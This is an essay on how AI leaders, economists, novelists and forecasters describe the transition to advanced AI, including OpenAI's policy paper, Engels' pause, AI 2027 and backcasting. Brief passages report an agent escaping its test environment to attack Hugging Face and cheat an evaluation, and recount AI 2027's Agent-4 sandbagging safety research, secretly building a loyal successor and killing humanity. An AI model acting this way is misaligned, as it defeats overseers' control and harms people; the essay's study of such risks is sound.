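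Critics find these warnings hard to accept from a man whose company builds AI. Quartz described the January essay as a billionaire begging society to restrain a technology that his own company is racing to build. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doesn't think the industry should regulate itself. Amodei may be sincere and still be the wrong person to set the pace of AI development, since every plan he proposes keeps Anthropic among the leading AI companies.

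Amodei replied in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He says that Anthropic exists to start a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that safer practices are possible and its rivals copy them. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies soon become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for whoever is in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

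The recruitment story is believable for practices that rivals can copy easily, such as publishing a safety report. It is much less convincing for slowing down, because a rival gains by not slowing down too. Anthropic also warns in its June framework that a firm that slows down alone loses the market to the others. In November Amodei therefore asked for legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

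His path now depends much more on governments than it did in 2024, especially rival ones. In June he expanded the entente into a plan for a global coalition that shares chips and defends its members, which The Decoder called "Cold War logic in AI clothing". Since September he has also wanted the United States to negotiate with China over AI safety while still denying it chips. The two countries have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Persuading China to accept a slower pace would be much harder, because the export controls are meant to keep it behind.

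## Sam Altman and OpenAI: from a gentle transition to transition policy

In June 2025, between Amodei's two essays, OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman published *The Gentle Singularity*, which argued that the transition would feel "impressive but manageable" to the people living through it. The singularity is an old name for the point at which machines surpass humans and progress becomes too fast to predict. Altman wrote that the takeoff had started and was so far much less weird than it seemed it should be. Ten months later, OpenAI published a list of policies for the transition.

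### A smooth curve and a two-step path

Altman begins by describing how quickly people get used to advances in AI. They are amazed that it can write a good paragraph, and soon they wonder when it will write a good novel. He asks readers to think back to 2020, when a forecast of something close to AGI by 2025 would have sounded wild, and to compare that with how the five years felt. He writes that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, but is one smooth curve.

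He also thinks people can adapt to almost anything. He accepts that whole classes of jobs will disappear and calls this one of the very hard parts, but he expects the world to get richer so quickly that people can seriously consider policies they never could before. He thinks they probably won't adopt a new social contract all at once, but that small changes will add up to something big over a few decades. Meanwhile, he expects people to find new things to do, as they did after the Industrial Revolution, partly because humans care about other humans and not very much about machines.

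Altman proposes two steps. The first is to solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably act on what people collectively want in the long term. The second is to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. Society would decide on broad limits for users, and Altman wants that conversation to start soon, but he doesn't say who should hold it. The essay hardly mentions government. He writes that with abundant intelligence and energy, and "good governance" in brackets, people could in theory have anything else.

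The calm years up to 2025 are some evidence for Altman's view that the transition will be gentle. So is 2026, when AI systems produced new mathematics, as he had forecast, and most people's lives went on much as before. But people would also have felt calm if AI had become this capable and most of its deployment was still to come.

AI progress can be smooth and still too fast for legislatures to keep up with. If a law takes three years to draft and pass, and AI capability doubles every year, systems will be eight times as capable when the law takes effect as when drafting began. If capability doubles every four months, they will be 512 times as capable. Altman expects progress to keep accelerating, with robots building other robots and perhaps a decade's research done in a month.

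The two steps have also not stayed in order. In July 2026 Altman said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). The week before, an agent running on two OpenAI models had escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI shut the models down, but it had clearly not finished the first step.

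### What the Industrial Revolution did to wages

Altman mentions the Industrial Revolution in passing, as a good example of people finding new work. They did find it, but for decades it may not have paid much better than the old work.

Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named this period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. Between 1780 and 1840, output per British worker rose by 46%, while real wages, meaning what pay could buy, rose by only 12%. Real wages did not rise at all from 1800 to 1830, when the famous inventions were coming into use. But from 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

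In Allen's model, the same process explains both periods. New technology increased the demand for capital, and the share of profits in national income rose from about 20% to more than 40%. Owners reinvested much of their profits, and once they had built up as much capital as the new technology required, wages began to rise along with output.

Other economic historians dispute Allen's figures. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, repeated Allen's calculation of output per worker and got 39%. He also pointed out that the 12% comes from an index by Charles Feinstein, while Allen's own wage series shows 18%. Gregory Clark, and Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, have published much higher estimates, though neither Allen nor Crafts thinks Clark's wage data are better than Feinstein's.

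| Estimate | Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 | Gain over a 30-year working life at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% | 6% |
| Allen's own series | 18% | 9% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% | 16% |
| Clark | 46.5% | 21% |

Crafts's main objection is that labour's share of national income did not fall. Crafts calculates that it rose from about 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, whereas Allen has it falling to 44%. Wages could buy only a little more and still take as large a share of employers' sales as before, because workers spent much of their pay on food while British factories sold cotton goods that were rapidly getting cheaper. Crafts thinks workers' living standards improved slowly mainly because productivity grew by less than 0.4% a year for six decades, while the population was growing unusually fast.

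Neither account gives Altman's view much support. If Crafts is right, the Industrial Revolution was too slow to be a useful precedent for the changes Altman expects. If Allen is right, faster investment might shorten the pause from decades to years, but in his model wages recovered because the growing stock of capital needed workers. Robots that run the whole supply chain, as Altman imagines, would not need many. All these figures are also averages, so they don't show that handloom weavers' earnings collapsed as power looms spread.

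The history only partly supports Altman's claim that growth makes new policy possible. In 1834, when the British economy was growing faster than ever, Parliament made poor relief harsher by tying it to the workhouse. It introduced old-age pensions in 1908 and unemployment insurance in 1911, after most men had gained the vote, and votes probably did at least as much as growth to bring pensions about. Altman is right that a social contract can accumulate in pieces and look large in retrospect, but a weaver who lost his trade in 1830 did not live to draw a pension.

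### Critics, and a case for muddling through

In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Zvi Mowshowitz objects that nobody can adapt to competing with something sufficiently more capable. His example is chess, where for a brief period a human working with a computer could beat a computer alone, until the human stopped adding anything. He is also unimpressed by Altman's assurance that people in the 2030s may still love their families and swim in lakes, because people did that in 1000 BCE.

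Zvi also thinks the two steps conflict. If every AI system acts on what humanity collectively wants, it isn't clear how much freedom individual users would have, or who would decide what humanity wants. He doesn't see why whoever controls superintelligence would voluntarily share it, either.

In his early 2026 essay *The Singularity Won't Be Gentle*, the statistician and political writer Nate Silver expects a severe political backlash, partly because AI threatens writers and other professionals who have unusual influence. Unlike the weavers of 1830, these people can vote and know how to run a campaign. The backlash might bring a new social contract sooner than Altman expects, but it might also lead to a ban on AI, which was supposed to fund that contract.

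Zvi himself offers one of the better defences of Altman. The journalist Matt Yglesias wished Altman would name the policies a richer world could consider. Zvi imagines an honest Altman replying that this would be unwise, because each policy would force a trade-off between things people hold sacred, and anyone who proposed one before it was plainly necessary would be attacked for nothing. In this imagined reply, a richer society can decide later, with help from better AI.

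The defence of gradualism is stronger than it sounds, because early plans can be badly wrong. A government that had set up permanent support in 2023 for mass unemployment by 2026 would have spent a great deal on a problem that had not arrived, and voters might not have trusted its next warning. Small changes made in response to visible harm are easier to correct. But gradualism works only if the harm becomes visible in time and the people who lose out can still demand a remedy. Zvi doubts they could. He thinks the elite of a very rich world would probably treat less fortunate people well, but that nothing would force them to.

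### Who would enact OpenAI's proposals, and when

OpenAI more or less answered Yglesias on 6 April 2026 with a 13-page paper. The company calls its proposals "intentionally early and exploratory" in the announcement, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* lists eleven ideas for the economy and nine for safety and oversight, including plans for containing AI systems that have escaped control.

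The best-known idea is a Public Wealth Fund. The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* explains that it would invest in AI companies and the broader economy and pay the returns directly to citizens. Congress would have to create it, but OpenAI suggests no date or size and leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out where the money comes from. Futurism complained that such a fund would tie the public's welfare to the booms and busts of the technology industry. That is a real risk if the boom ends early, but if AI profits and job losses rise together, the fund's payments would be largest when people most needed them.

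The tax proposals are meant to keep Social Security and healthcare funded when less of national income comes from wages. OpenAI wants higher capital gains taxes on the richest, corporate taxes on lasting AI-driven returns, and taxes related to automated labour. Congress would also have to pass these, and OpenAI doesn't specify the rates or what would trigger the taxes. Tax officials would have to decide which profits count as AI-driven, which would get harder as more firms adopt AI.

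The safety net would depend on measures that governments would track, such as the unemployment rate and job losses by region or industry, according to Research Live's *OpenAI encourages employers to convert AI efficiency gains into employee benefits*. When these crossed set thresholds, cash assistance, training vouchers and more flexible unemployment benefits would start automatically, and they would end once conditions stabilised. This could save months of argument during a crisis if a legislature had already passed the law. But OpenAI names no thresholds, whereas Anthropic's framework two months later named 5% and 10% unemployment. It is also unclear whether the assistance would end if unemployment stabilised at 15%.

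The shorter working week would require the least government action. NDTV reports that OpenAI wants incentives for employers and unions to try a 32-hour week at full pay with no loss of output, and then to make it permanent or give workers the saved hours as paid leave. Workers would have to produce 25% more per hour than in a 40-hour week. An employer whose staff managed that could instead keep the 40-hour week and dismiss a fifth of them, so the incentive would have to be worth more than those wages. Only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union that could bargain over the choice.

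### "Regulatory nihilism" and a 5% stake

Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote that changes this fundamental would not simply emerge, and that the paper was therefore public relations that provided "cover for regulatory nihilism". *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) collected this and other reactions. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, said she had heard all the ideas at Senate forums in 2023 and 2024, and that real mechanisms were missing. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI liked the proposals on auditing and incident reporting. But he pointed out that Leading the Future, a political action committee whose biggest donor is OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was campaigning against the sponsor of New York's AI safety law.

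Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* was more favourable, calling the paper more visionary and comprehensive than anything governments had produced. Both judgements can be true. Leicht suggested that the industry put its lobbying money behind the agenda, which is a fair test of whether OpenAI means it.

OpenAI has so far spent modestly on the details. In August it announced 14 grants worth $1 million in total, plus up to $1 million in credits for its models (*New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, 2026). Some of the grants address the missing triggers. A commission run by two Washington think tanks will match signs of disruption to policy responses, and the Progressive Policy Institute will design insurance that pays out when a whole occupation changes. The results are due in 2027, about two years after Altman said the takeoff had started.

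The wealth fund has advanced furthest, mostly through people outside OpenAI. In June Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, which would go into a public fund (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). His office estimates that every American would receive $1,000 a year. The bill specifies most of what OpenAI left open, but it had no official cosponsors when Fortune (2026) covered it that month. President Trump also wanted the government to own part of the AI companies. His commerce secretary favoured a sovereign wealth fund, while his treasury secretary preferred to put the shares into Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children.

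News emerged in July that OpenAI might give the government a 5% stake and hoped other developers would do the same. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary. The sums are small compared with Sanders's. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion and the government paid out 5% of its stake's value each year, each American would get about $7 a year. Similar stakes in ten companies of that size would yield about $70.

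A stake would also make OpenAI's regulator a shareholder, giving the government a financial interest in models whose release it may need to limit. The talks became public days after Washington had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Tom's Hardware. An analysis in Fortune (2026) pointed out that money from the stake might never reach people who had lost jobs, because no existing rule would direct it to them. Still, the talks suggest that OpenAI wants at least one of its ideas enacted.

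### Hassabis, Musk and Zuckerberg

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects a rougher transition than Altman does. He told the *Guardian* in August 2025 that AI could be ten times as big as the Industrial Revolution and perhaps ten times as fast. At that speed, changes like those Allen describes over sixty years would take six, a period with three congressional elections. Hassabis hopes for "radical abundance" but regards its fair distribution as more of a political question. At Davos in January 2026, he said a somewhat slower pace would give society time to get this right, but that slowing down would require coordination.

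Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, has called for a universal income paid by government cheque, according to Thomson Reuters. In January 2026 he also advised people not to worry about saving for retirement because, he said, money would hardly matter in ten or twenty years. Anyone who follows that advice will depend in old age on the transition finishing on time and on Congress providing the income.

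Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejects the idea of central systems that do all the work while people live on handouts. In a July 2025 letter, he promised everyone a "personal superintelligence" and called the rest of the decade decisive. He did not explain how people would earn a living if employers had superintelligence too.

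## Stories and forecasts that narrate the transition, and AI 2027

A chief executive can leave out how people will pay their rent during the transition, but a novelist who sets a story in those years has to give the characters some way to support themselves. A forecaster who writes year by year also has to choose what happens next, even without a good idea of what that will be.

### Three stories set inside the change

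Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005) follows one family through the twenty-first century in nine linked stories. Manfred Macx gives his inventions away and lives on favours from the people he makes rich, which baffles the American tax authorities. His daughter escapes her mother by selling herself into slavery to a company that she will one day control through a trust. In both cases the laws still apply but no longer do what legislators intended, which seems likely to happen in the real transition too.

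Then the daughter and her friends send copies of their minds to another star. By the time they return, decades later, automated businesses run the inner solar system under what Stross calls Economics 2.0, and no unaltered human can take part in it. The voyage carries the characters past the transition, much as Bellamy's mesmerist does. The book includes short bulletins on the solar system in each decade, but they seldom explain who made the decisions.

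Marshall Brain, who founded the website HowStuffWorks, stayed closer to ordinary work in *Manna* (2003). A fast-food restaurant installs software that manages its staff through headsets, one small instruction at a time. The software saves money, so other chains buy it too. The systems share their records on workers, so anyone who loses one job struggles to find another. Once robots can see well enough to do the work, the owners replace the staff with them, and the government houses the unemployed in cheap dormitories.

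At every step in Brain's story, somebody has an obvious reason to act, and the story keeps showing the people who lose out. But Brain uses a shortcut to get his narrator out of the dormitory. Two women tell him that his father once bought him a place in a project in Australia, where robots support every shareholder equally. He flies there and finds the good society already running. Nobody reforms America, and people whose fathers didn't buy them a place stay in the dormitories.

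Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote *The Gentle Romance* about living through the transition to a utopia. A man buys augmented-reality glasses and eventually switches on their AI assistant, which learns to predict him. Over a very long life, he merges with it and with other people. Each change is small enough for him to accept at the time, so Ngo doesn't need a character who sleeps through the transition. He does this by focusing on the man's inner life and relationships and keeping wages, elections and wars in the background.

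### Asking what happens next

Daniel Kokotajlo, who objected to the happy endings that the worldbuilding contest required, had already tried another method in August 2021, when he posted *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it was true, wrote a history of 2023 on that basis, and continued in the same way. He argued that most authors work backwards from an ending they already know, whereas real events run forwards. He admitted that some steps seemed implausible even to him, and that he kept them because he couldn't think of anything better.

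He meant to continue until the story reached "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc." but published nothing beyond 2026, so the most successful story of this kind stopped roughly where the middle years begin. In a later introduction, which Manuel reposted on the EA Forum, he said that he had "chickened out". The blogger Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after the post, which kept him from speculating freely in public while he worked there.

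The part he did publish held up well. More than a year before ChatGPT, he predicted that AI models would reason in written steps, that companies would spend $100 million on a single training run, and that the United States would restrict chip exports. He expected the export controls in 2024, two years later than they came, and the flood of AI propaganda he predicted never came. Alexander is not a neutral judge, since the two later worked together, but anyone can check these predictions against the date of the post.

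Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel. To write *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) started from the present and repeatedly asked "what would happen next". Many times, they reached an ending, discarded the story and began again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people, according to the online edition.

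### From coding agents to a committee vote

The main actor in the story is OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the field. It focuses on AI that can speed up AI research, because whoever automates research first can pull ahead. AI 2027 expresses this speedup as a multiplier on algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods rather than computing power. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as its human researchers would make in a week and a half without AI.

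| Date in the story | OpenBrain's AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a good but scatterbrained programmer | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as top research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, better than any human programmer | 4 |
| June 2027 | 250,000 copies of Agent-3, organised like a company | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better than any human AI researcher | 50 |

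Research speeds up less than the size of the workforce suggests. In March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed, but its research goes only four times as fast, because every new idea still needs an experiment and the company has a limited number of chips.

In AI 2027, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's Agent-2 in February 2027 because China is short of chips and expects OpenBrain's security to improve. The theft keeps DeepCent, the leading Chinese developer, within a few months of OpenBrain, so every later proposal to slow down seems to give China the lead.

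Meanwhile, OpenBrain's training rewards its models for succeeding at tasks and for seeming honest. Agent-4 comes to pursue success and influence, and treats its developers' rules as a hindrance. Its monitors notice that it does better at some safety research when they add random noise to its workings, which suggests it has been doing this research badly on purpose. In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's warning to the *New York Times*. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, who must decide whether to stop using Agent-4 with DeepCent only two months behind.

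The events in AI 2027 form a causal chain. The thieves, the whistleblower and the committee members all have reasons to act when they do, and a reader can dispute each reason. The story branches at the point of greatest danger. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so two members switching sides would change the outcome.

### The years after the vote

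If the committee votes to continue, Agent-4 secretly designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4. By the end of 2027 people no longer have a realistic chance of regaining control, although they don't know it. In 2029 American and Chinese AI systems negotiate a peace treaty that really serves only the machines. In mid-2030 the resulting AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

If the committee slows down, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds a weaker model whose reasoning people can read. The President takes computing power from rival American companies and gives it to OpenBrain, which then trains a series of more capable models that do what people want. OpenBrain has superintelligence by April 2028. The United States and China make a deal, basic income becomes common, and by about 2030 people are settling the solar system.

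AI 2027 covers its later years, when most people stop being needed for work, in much less detail. It divides 2027 into twelve monthly sections, but the racing ending has only one section each for 2028, 2029 and 2030. The slowdown ending continues month by month until November 2028, then covers each of the next two years in a few paragraphs.

Politicians do respond to job losses in the slowdown ending. Congress passes one-off payments in late 2027, and both parties promise a basic income in May 2028. But by October 2028, when the losses are much larger, the government's AI systems handle the change "so adroitly that people are happy to be replaced". The reader never learns how large the payments are or who fought over them. Almost the same sentence appears in the racing ending, where the AI managing the transition is working to take power from humans. Like Amodei, AI 2027 leaves the economic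 settlement to an AI capable enough to find one.

AI 2027 also leaves open who governs the world at the end, even though it gives the month in which spies steal a model. In the slowdown ending, the Oversight Committee controls the AI systems and so could overrule any election. AI 2027 explains why the committee's members might give up this power, for example because some of them would warn Congress about a plot, and why others might seize it. It treats both outcomes as plausible and adds that the real struggle would probably have taken place in 2028, out of sight.

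*AI 2027* bases its forecast up to 2026 largely on existing trends, and warns that predicting a superintelligence's strategy is like predicting the moves of a much better chess player. It also emphasises that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a commentary published on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the racing ending the only realistic one and complains of "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending.

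Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, partly agreed when he spoke to Filan (2026) in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP. He said the team had tried for a while to write a good ending that would still work if researchers needed more than two or three months to make AI safe. They couldn't find a version that seemed realistic, because it required so much of the governments involved. This is evidence that even people determined to write about the middle years can get stuck there. In July 2026 the same team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which recommends a path year by year.

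### How the forecast has held up

The AI Futures Project has checked its own work more carefully than most forecasters do. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compares the actual rate of progress on each measure with the rate in the story, so a score of 1 means that progress was on schedule. It averages the scores by category and concludes that the world was moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. A simple average of all 15 predictions would have given 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, and the project didn't want those to dominate.

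The scores varied a lot. AI 2027 predicted that the best AI would go from 72% to 85% on a standard programming benchmark by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. AI had sped up research much less than expected, but one of the graders explained in a comment at Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the starting point. The race between the top American companies was also closer than predicted, with zero to two months between them instead of three to nine.

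*AI 2027* appeared in April 2025 and depicts superintelligence arriving 32 months later. At 65% of that pace, it would take 49 months and arrive around May 2029, only 17 months later than in the scenario. The authors thought it would probably take somewhat longer, because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts earlier again. They forecast when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Programming agents had improved faster than they expected over the previous few months, and Anthropic's Claude Code alone was bringing in revenue at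 a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimated pace of progress to between 70% and 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. It also offered a simple way to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. The method defines *u* as how many times as fast programmers work with AI, and assumes that the gain, *u* − 1, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimates that *u* is now 2, that the gain doubles every 5 months, and that an automated coder requires a *u* of 20. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028.

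The present value of *u* is uncertain. Anthropic's staff put it at about 4 in an internal survey, which would bring the date forward to autumn 2027. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, got results as low as 1.04 in a study of programmers, though it thinks these results are too low because people who find AI most useful were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04 puts the date at spring 2030. A 75-fold disagreement about today's gain therefore moves the date by only about two and a half years. The forecast depends far more on the assumption that the doubling continues, and it would be badly wrong if the last few programming tasks turned out to be much harder than the rest.

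By late 2026, AI was doing a substantial part of AI research but still needed people. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed without help about 46% of the research tasks they received in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, seven months after a comparable system appears in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

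The technical developments have therefore followed the predicted sequence well so far, though somewhat more slowly. The political predictions have been less accurate. In the story, China's leaders start to merge the country's AI companies in mid-2026, which the August update counts as a miss. AI 2027 could forecast revenue and programming ability by extrapolating trends, but it had no trend to extrapolate for a decision by China's leaders. That is a bad sign for the rest of the story, because almost everything after the committee's vote depends on such decisions.

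### Forecasts about jobs, markets and government

Other writers have spent more time on society. Rudolf Laine, who blogs as L Rudolf L, published *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* two months before *AI 2027*, and Alexander acknowledges him as a predecessor. Laine also works forward from the present, but he devotes whole chapters to how companies compete once AI does their office work, the social movements and cults that form around AI, and the jobs people find when white-collar work ends. His history runs ten years longer than the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, so he has to describe people who have lived with these changes for years.

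In February 2026 the financial research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which it presented as a scenario, not a prediction. The scenario is written as a memo from June 2028, when American unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its peak. In the memo, companies lay off office workers and use the savings to buy more AI. The workers spend less, so other companies lose sales and cut costs by buying AI too. Loans to software firms go bad, and banks begin to worry about the mortgages of professionals who had always been safe borrowers.

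Each company in this chain acts sensibly and makes the crisis worse. The weakest step is the fall in spending. If AI lets the economy produce more, somebody receives the extra income, so Citrini has to assume that the owners won't spend or invest enough of it to replace what workers used to buy. The timing also looks doubtful, since the memo has the layoffs starting in early 2026, and American unemployment was still 4.2% that June. But the memo is unusual in covering the middle years without describing an end state. It stops during the crisis, with Congress still arguing over payments to people who have lost their jobs.

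Investors took the memo seriously. On the first trading day after publication, the Dow Jones index fell by about 1.7%, and shares in DoorDash and American Express, which the memo discussed, fell by about 7%. Investors were also reacting to new tariffs that day, so the memo can't explain the whole fall. But the losses at companies it named are hard to explain without it, even though Citrini had reported no new facts about them.

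That June, the British Government Office for Science published five scenarios of its own in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). They range from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and AI causes less disruption than expected, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and countries neglect safety to race each other. In "Transformation Economy", AI replaces people in most tasks and most of the profits go to foreign companies.

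The office built its original set of scenarios in 2023 from five uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes and how far countries cooperate. Each uncertainty had two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. The team removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the 2026 update, the office made job loss a sixth uncertainty, because AI could spread widely without replacing many workers. The office does not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

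None of the five scenarios includes any response from the British government. The office says openly that it left policy out so that officials could use the scenarios to test their own. This is a good reason, but it means that the scenarios run to 2030 without any action from the most important domestic actor, even as people lose their jobs. A department that wants to know whether a tax on foreign AI companies would work, or whether Washington would retaliate, has to add those developments itself.

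### Detail and probability

The most common objection to stories like *AI 2027* is that readers mistake vivid detail for probability. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an example in 1983. They asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The forecasters rated the combination about three times as likely, although it can't be more likely than the break alone. The invasion gave them a reason to imagine the break. Every cause that Kokotajlo's team adds to its story could have the same effect on readers.

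A pseudonymous critic called titotal made a related complaint in June 2025. He found serious faults in the mathematical model behind the 2027 date, and he objected to the team attaching a rough model to a gripping story and promoting the two together. Lifland told Filan that some of the technical criticisms were right and that the team had changed the model in response, but he rejected the argument that the exercise had little value.

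Lifland's account of how the team worked gives the critics some further support. The team did much of the work on the timing forecasts after writing the story, and changed little because moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely single year, and because "it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested reading the story as a fast scenario, at about the 80th percentile for speed.

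Lifland's main reply is that the team had to trade likelihood against usefulness. A vague forecast is more likely to be true, but it gives critics nothing definite to dispute. The team had to choose a particular set of goals for Agent-4, for example, and Lifland recalls giving that choice a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. He also points out that a writer who always picks the most likely next event will describe a future that is too uneventful. If there is a 3% chance each month of some extraordinary event, the best guess for any given month is that none will happen, but the chance of at least one within two years is slightly over 50%.

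This is a good defence of writing detailed scenarios, but it doesn't stop people from misreading them. AI 2027 has two endings, partly to avoid seeming too certain of either. Many readers fixed on the year in the title anyway, and in November 2025 the team added a note explaining that 2027 had been its most likely year when the scenario was published, but that its median estimates were somewhat later. Competing stories of similar quality would probably help more than any disclaimer, because a reader who has found three different futures believable is less likely to expect any one of them. The AI Futures Project offered prizes for alternatives, but Lifland was disappointed with the entries.

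## Planning backwards from a chosen future

Kokotajlo's team wrote *AI 2027* by repeatedly asking what would happen next. The answers may disappoint anyone who hopes for a good future. The team's later *AI 2040: Plan A* is instead a wish list and a road map, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains, though it also starts from the present. In backcasting, planners first choose a desired future and then work backwards to the steps that would produce it. The worldbuilding contest used a loose version of this, asking for a happy 2045 and a timeline leading there. Energy analysts developed the method fifty years ago, and one researcher later followed up on three Dutch projects that had used it.

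### From energy forecasts to energy choices

In the mid-1970s, American energy forecasters extended past trends and concluded that the country would need far more power, and so a great many coal and nuclear plants. In *Energy Strategy*, the physicist Amory Lovins (1976) compared two paths that the United States might follow over the next 50 years. The "hard path" continued past trends, while the "soft path" combined energy efficiency with a shift to renewable sources. Lovins later recalled, in an article for the sustainability site Trellis, that until then nobody had put forward a coherent alternative.

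*Backcasting for a sustainable future* (Quist, 2007), a Dutch doctoral thesis, traces backcasting to Lovins's assumption that future energy demand depends mainly on policy decisions made now. If so, a government that forecasts demand is partly forecasting its own behaviour. It might as well decide what future it wants and work out which policies lead there.

The fifty years Lovins wrote about ended in October 2026. Americans use far less energy than the forecasters of the 1970s expected, but fossil fuels still supply about four fifths of it. Saving energy often paid for itself, whereas replacing fossil fuels meant taking customers from some of the largest companies in the world.

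The Canadian researcher John Robinson named the method "energy backcasting" in 1982. In *Futures under glass: A recipe for people who hate to predict*, Robinson (1990) proposed using it for changes of all kinds over 20 to 100 years. In his six steps, the analyst decides what the study is for, sets goals and constraints, describes the present system, lists the outside factors that the plan can't control, builds a scenario that reaches the goal, and examines its social, economic and environmental effects. If the scenario is physically inconsistent or does too much harm, the analyst revises it. Robinson wanted people to compare what different futures would require of them, rather than produce a blueprint.

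Karl Dreborg, a Swedish researcher, argued in 1996 that backcasting suits some problems better than forecasting. Quist describes these as complex, persistent problems that need major change, where present trends are part of the trouble and markets don't deal with the side effects. The time horizon must also be long enough for real alternatives to develop. Job loss from AI meets most of these conditions, but perhaps not the last. Robinson's shortest horizon was 20 years, and several people who build AI expect most of the change within ten.

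### Room for the middle years

A planner can work backwards and still leave a large gap between the present and the goal. Three Horizons, a workshop method that Andrew Curry and Anthony Hodgson described in 2008, makes that gap harder to overlook. *Three horizons* (Sharpe, Hodgson and colleagues, 2016) explains how facilitators run it. Participants draw three curves on a chart, with time along the bottom and the prevalence of each way of doing things up the side. The curve for today's system falls as the system copes less and less well with new conditions. The curve for its eventual replacement starts near zero and rises. The third curve, for what people try out in the meantime, forms a hump between them. Sharpe and colleagues call this a "turbulent domain".

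Participants first discuss what is going wrong now and what future they want. They then look for small examples of that future that already exist. For a future in which everyone has an income from AI, they might pick the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. They turn to the years in between only after this, and finish by listing what they want to keep from the old system.

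For each innovation in the middle, participants ask whether it helps the new system grow or keeps the old one going. Solar panels, for example, might turn households into producers of electricity, or the existing power companies might take control of them and carry on much as before. In a British government project on transport, participants concluded that faster and more efficient travel would relieve some problems for a while but increase demand later. They thought linking transport services to walking, cycling and new kinds of town planning was more likely to change how people travel.

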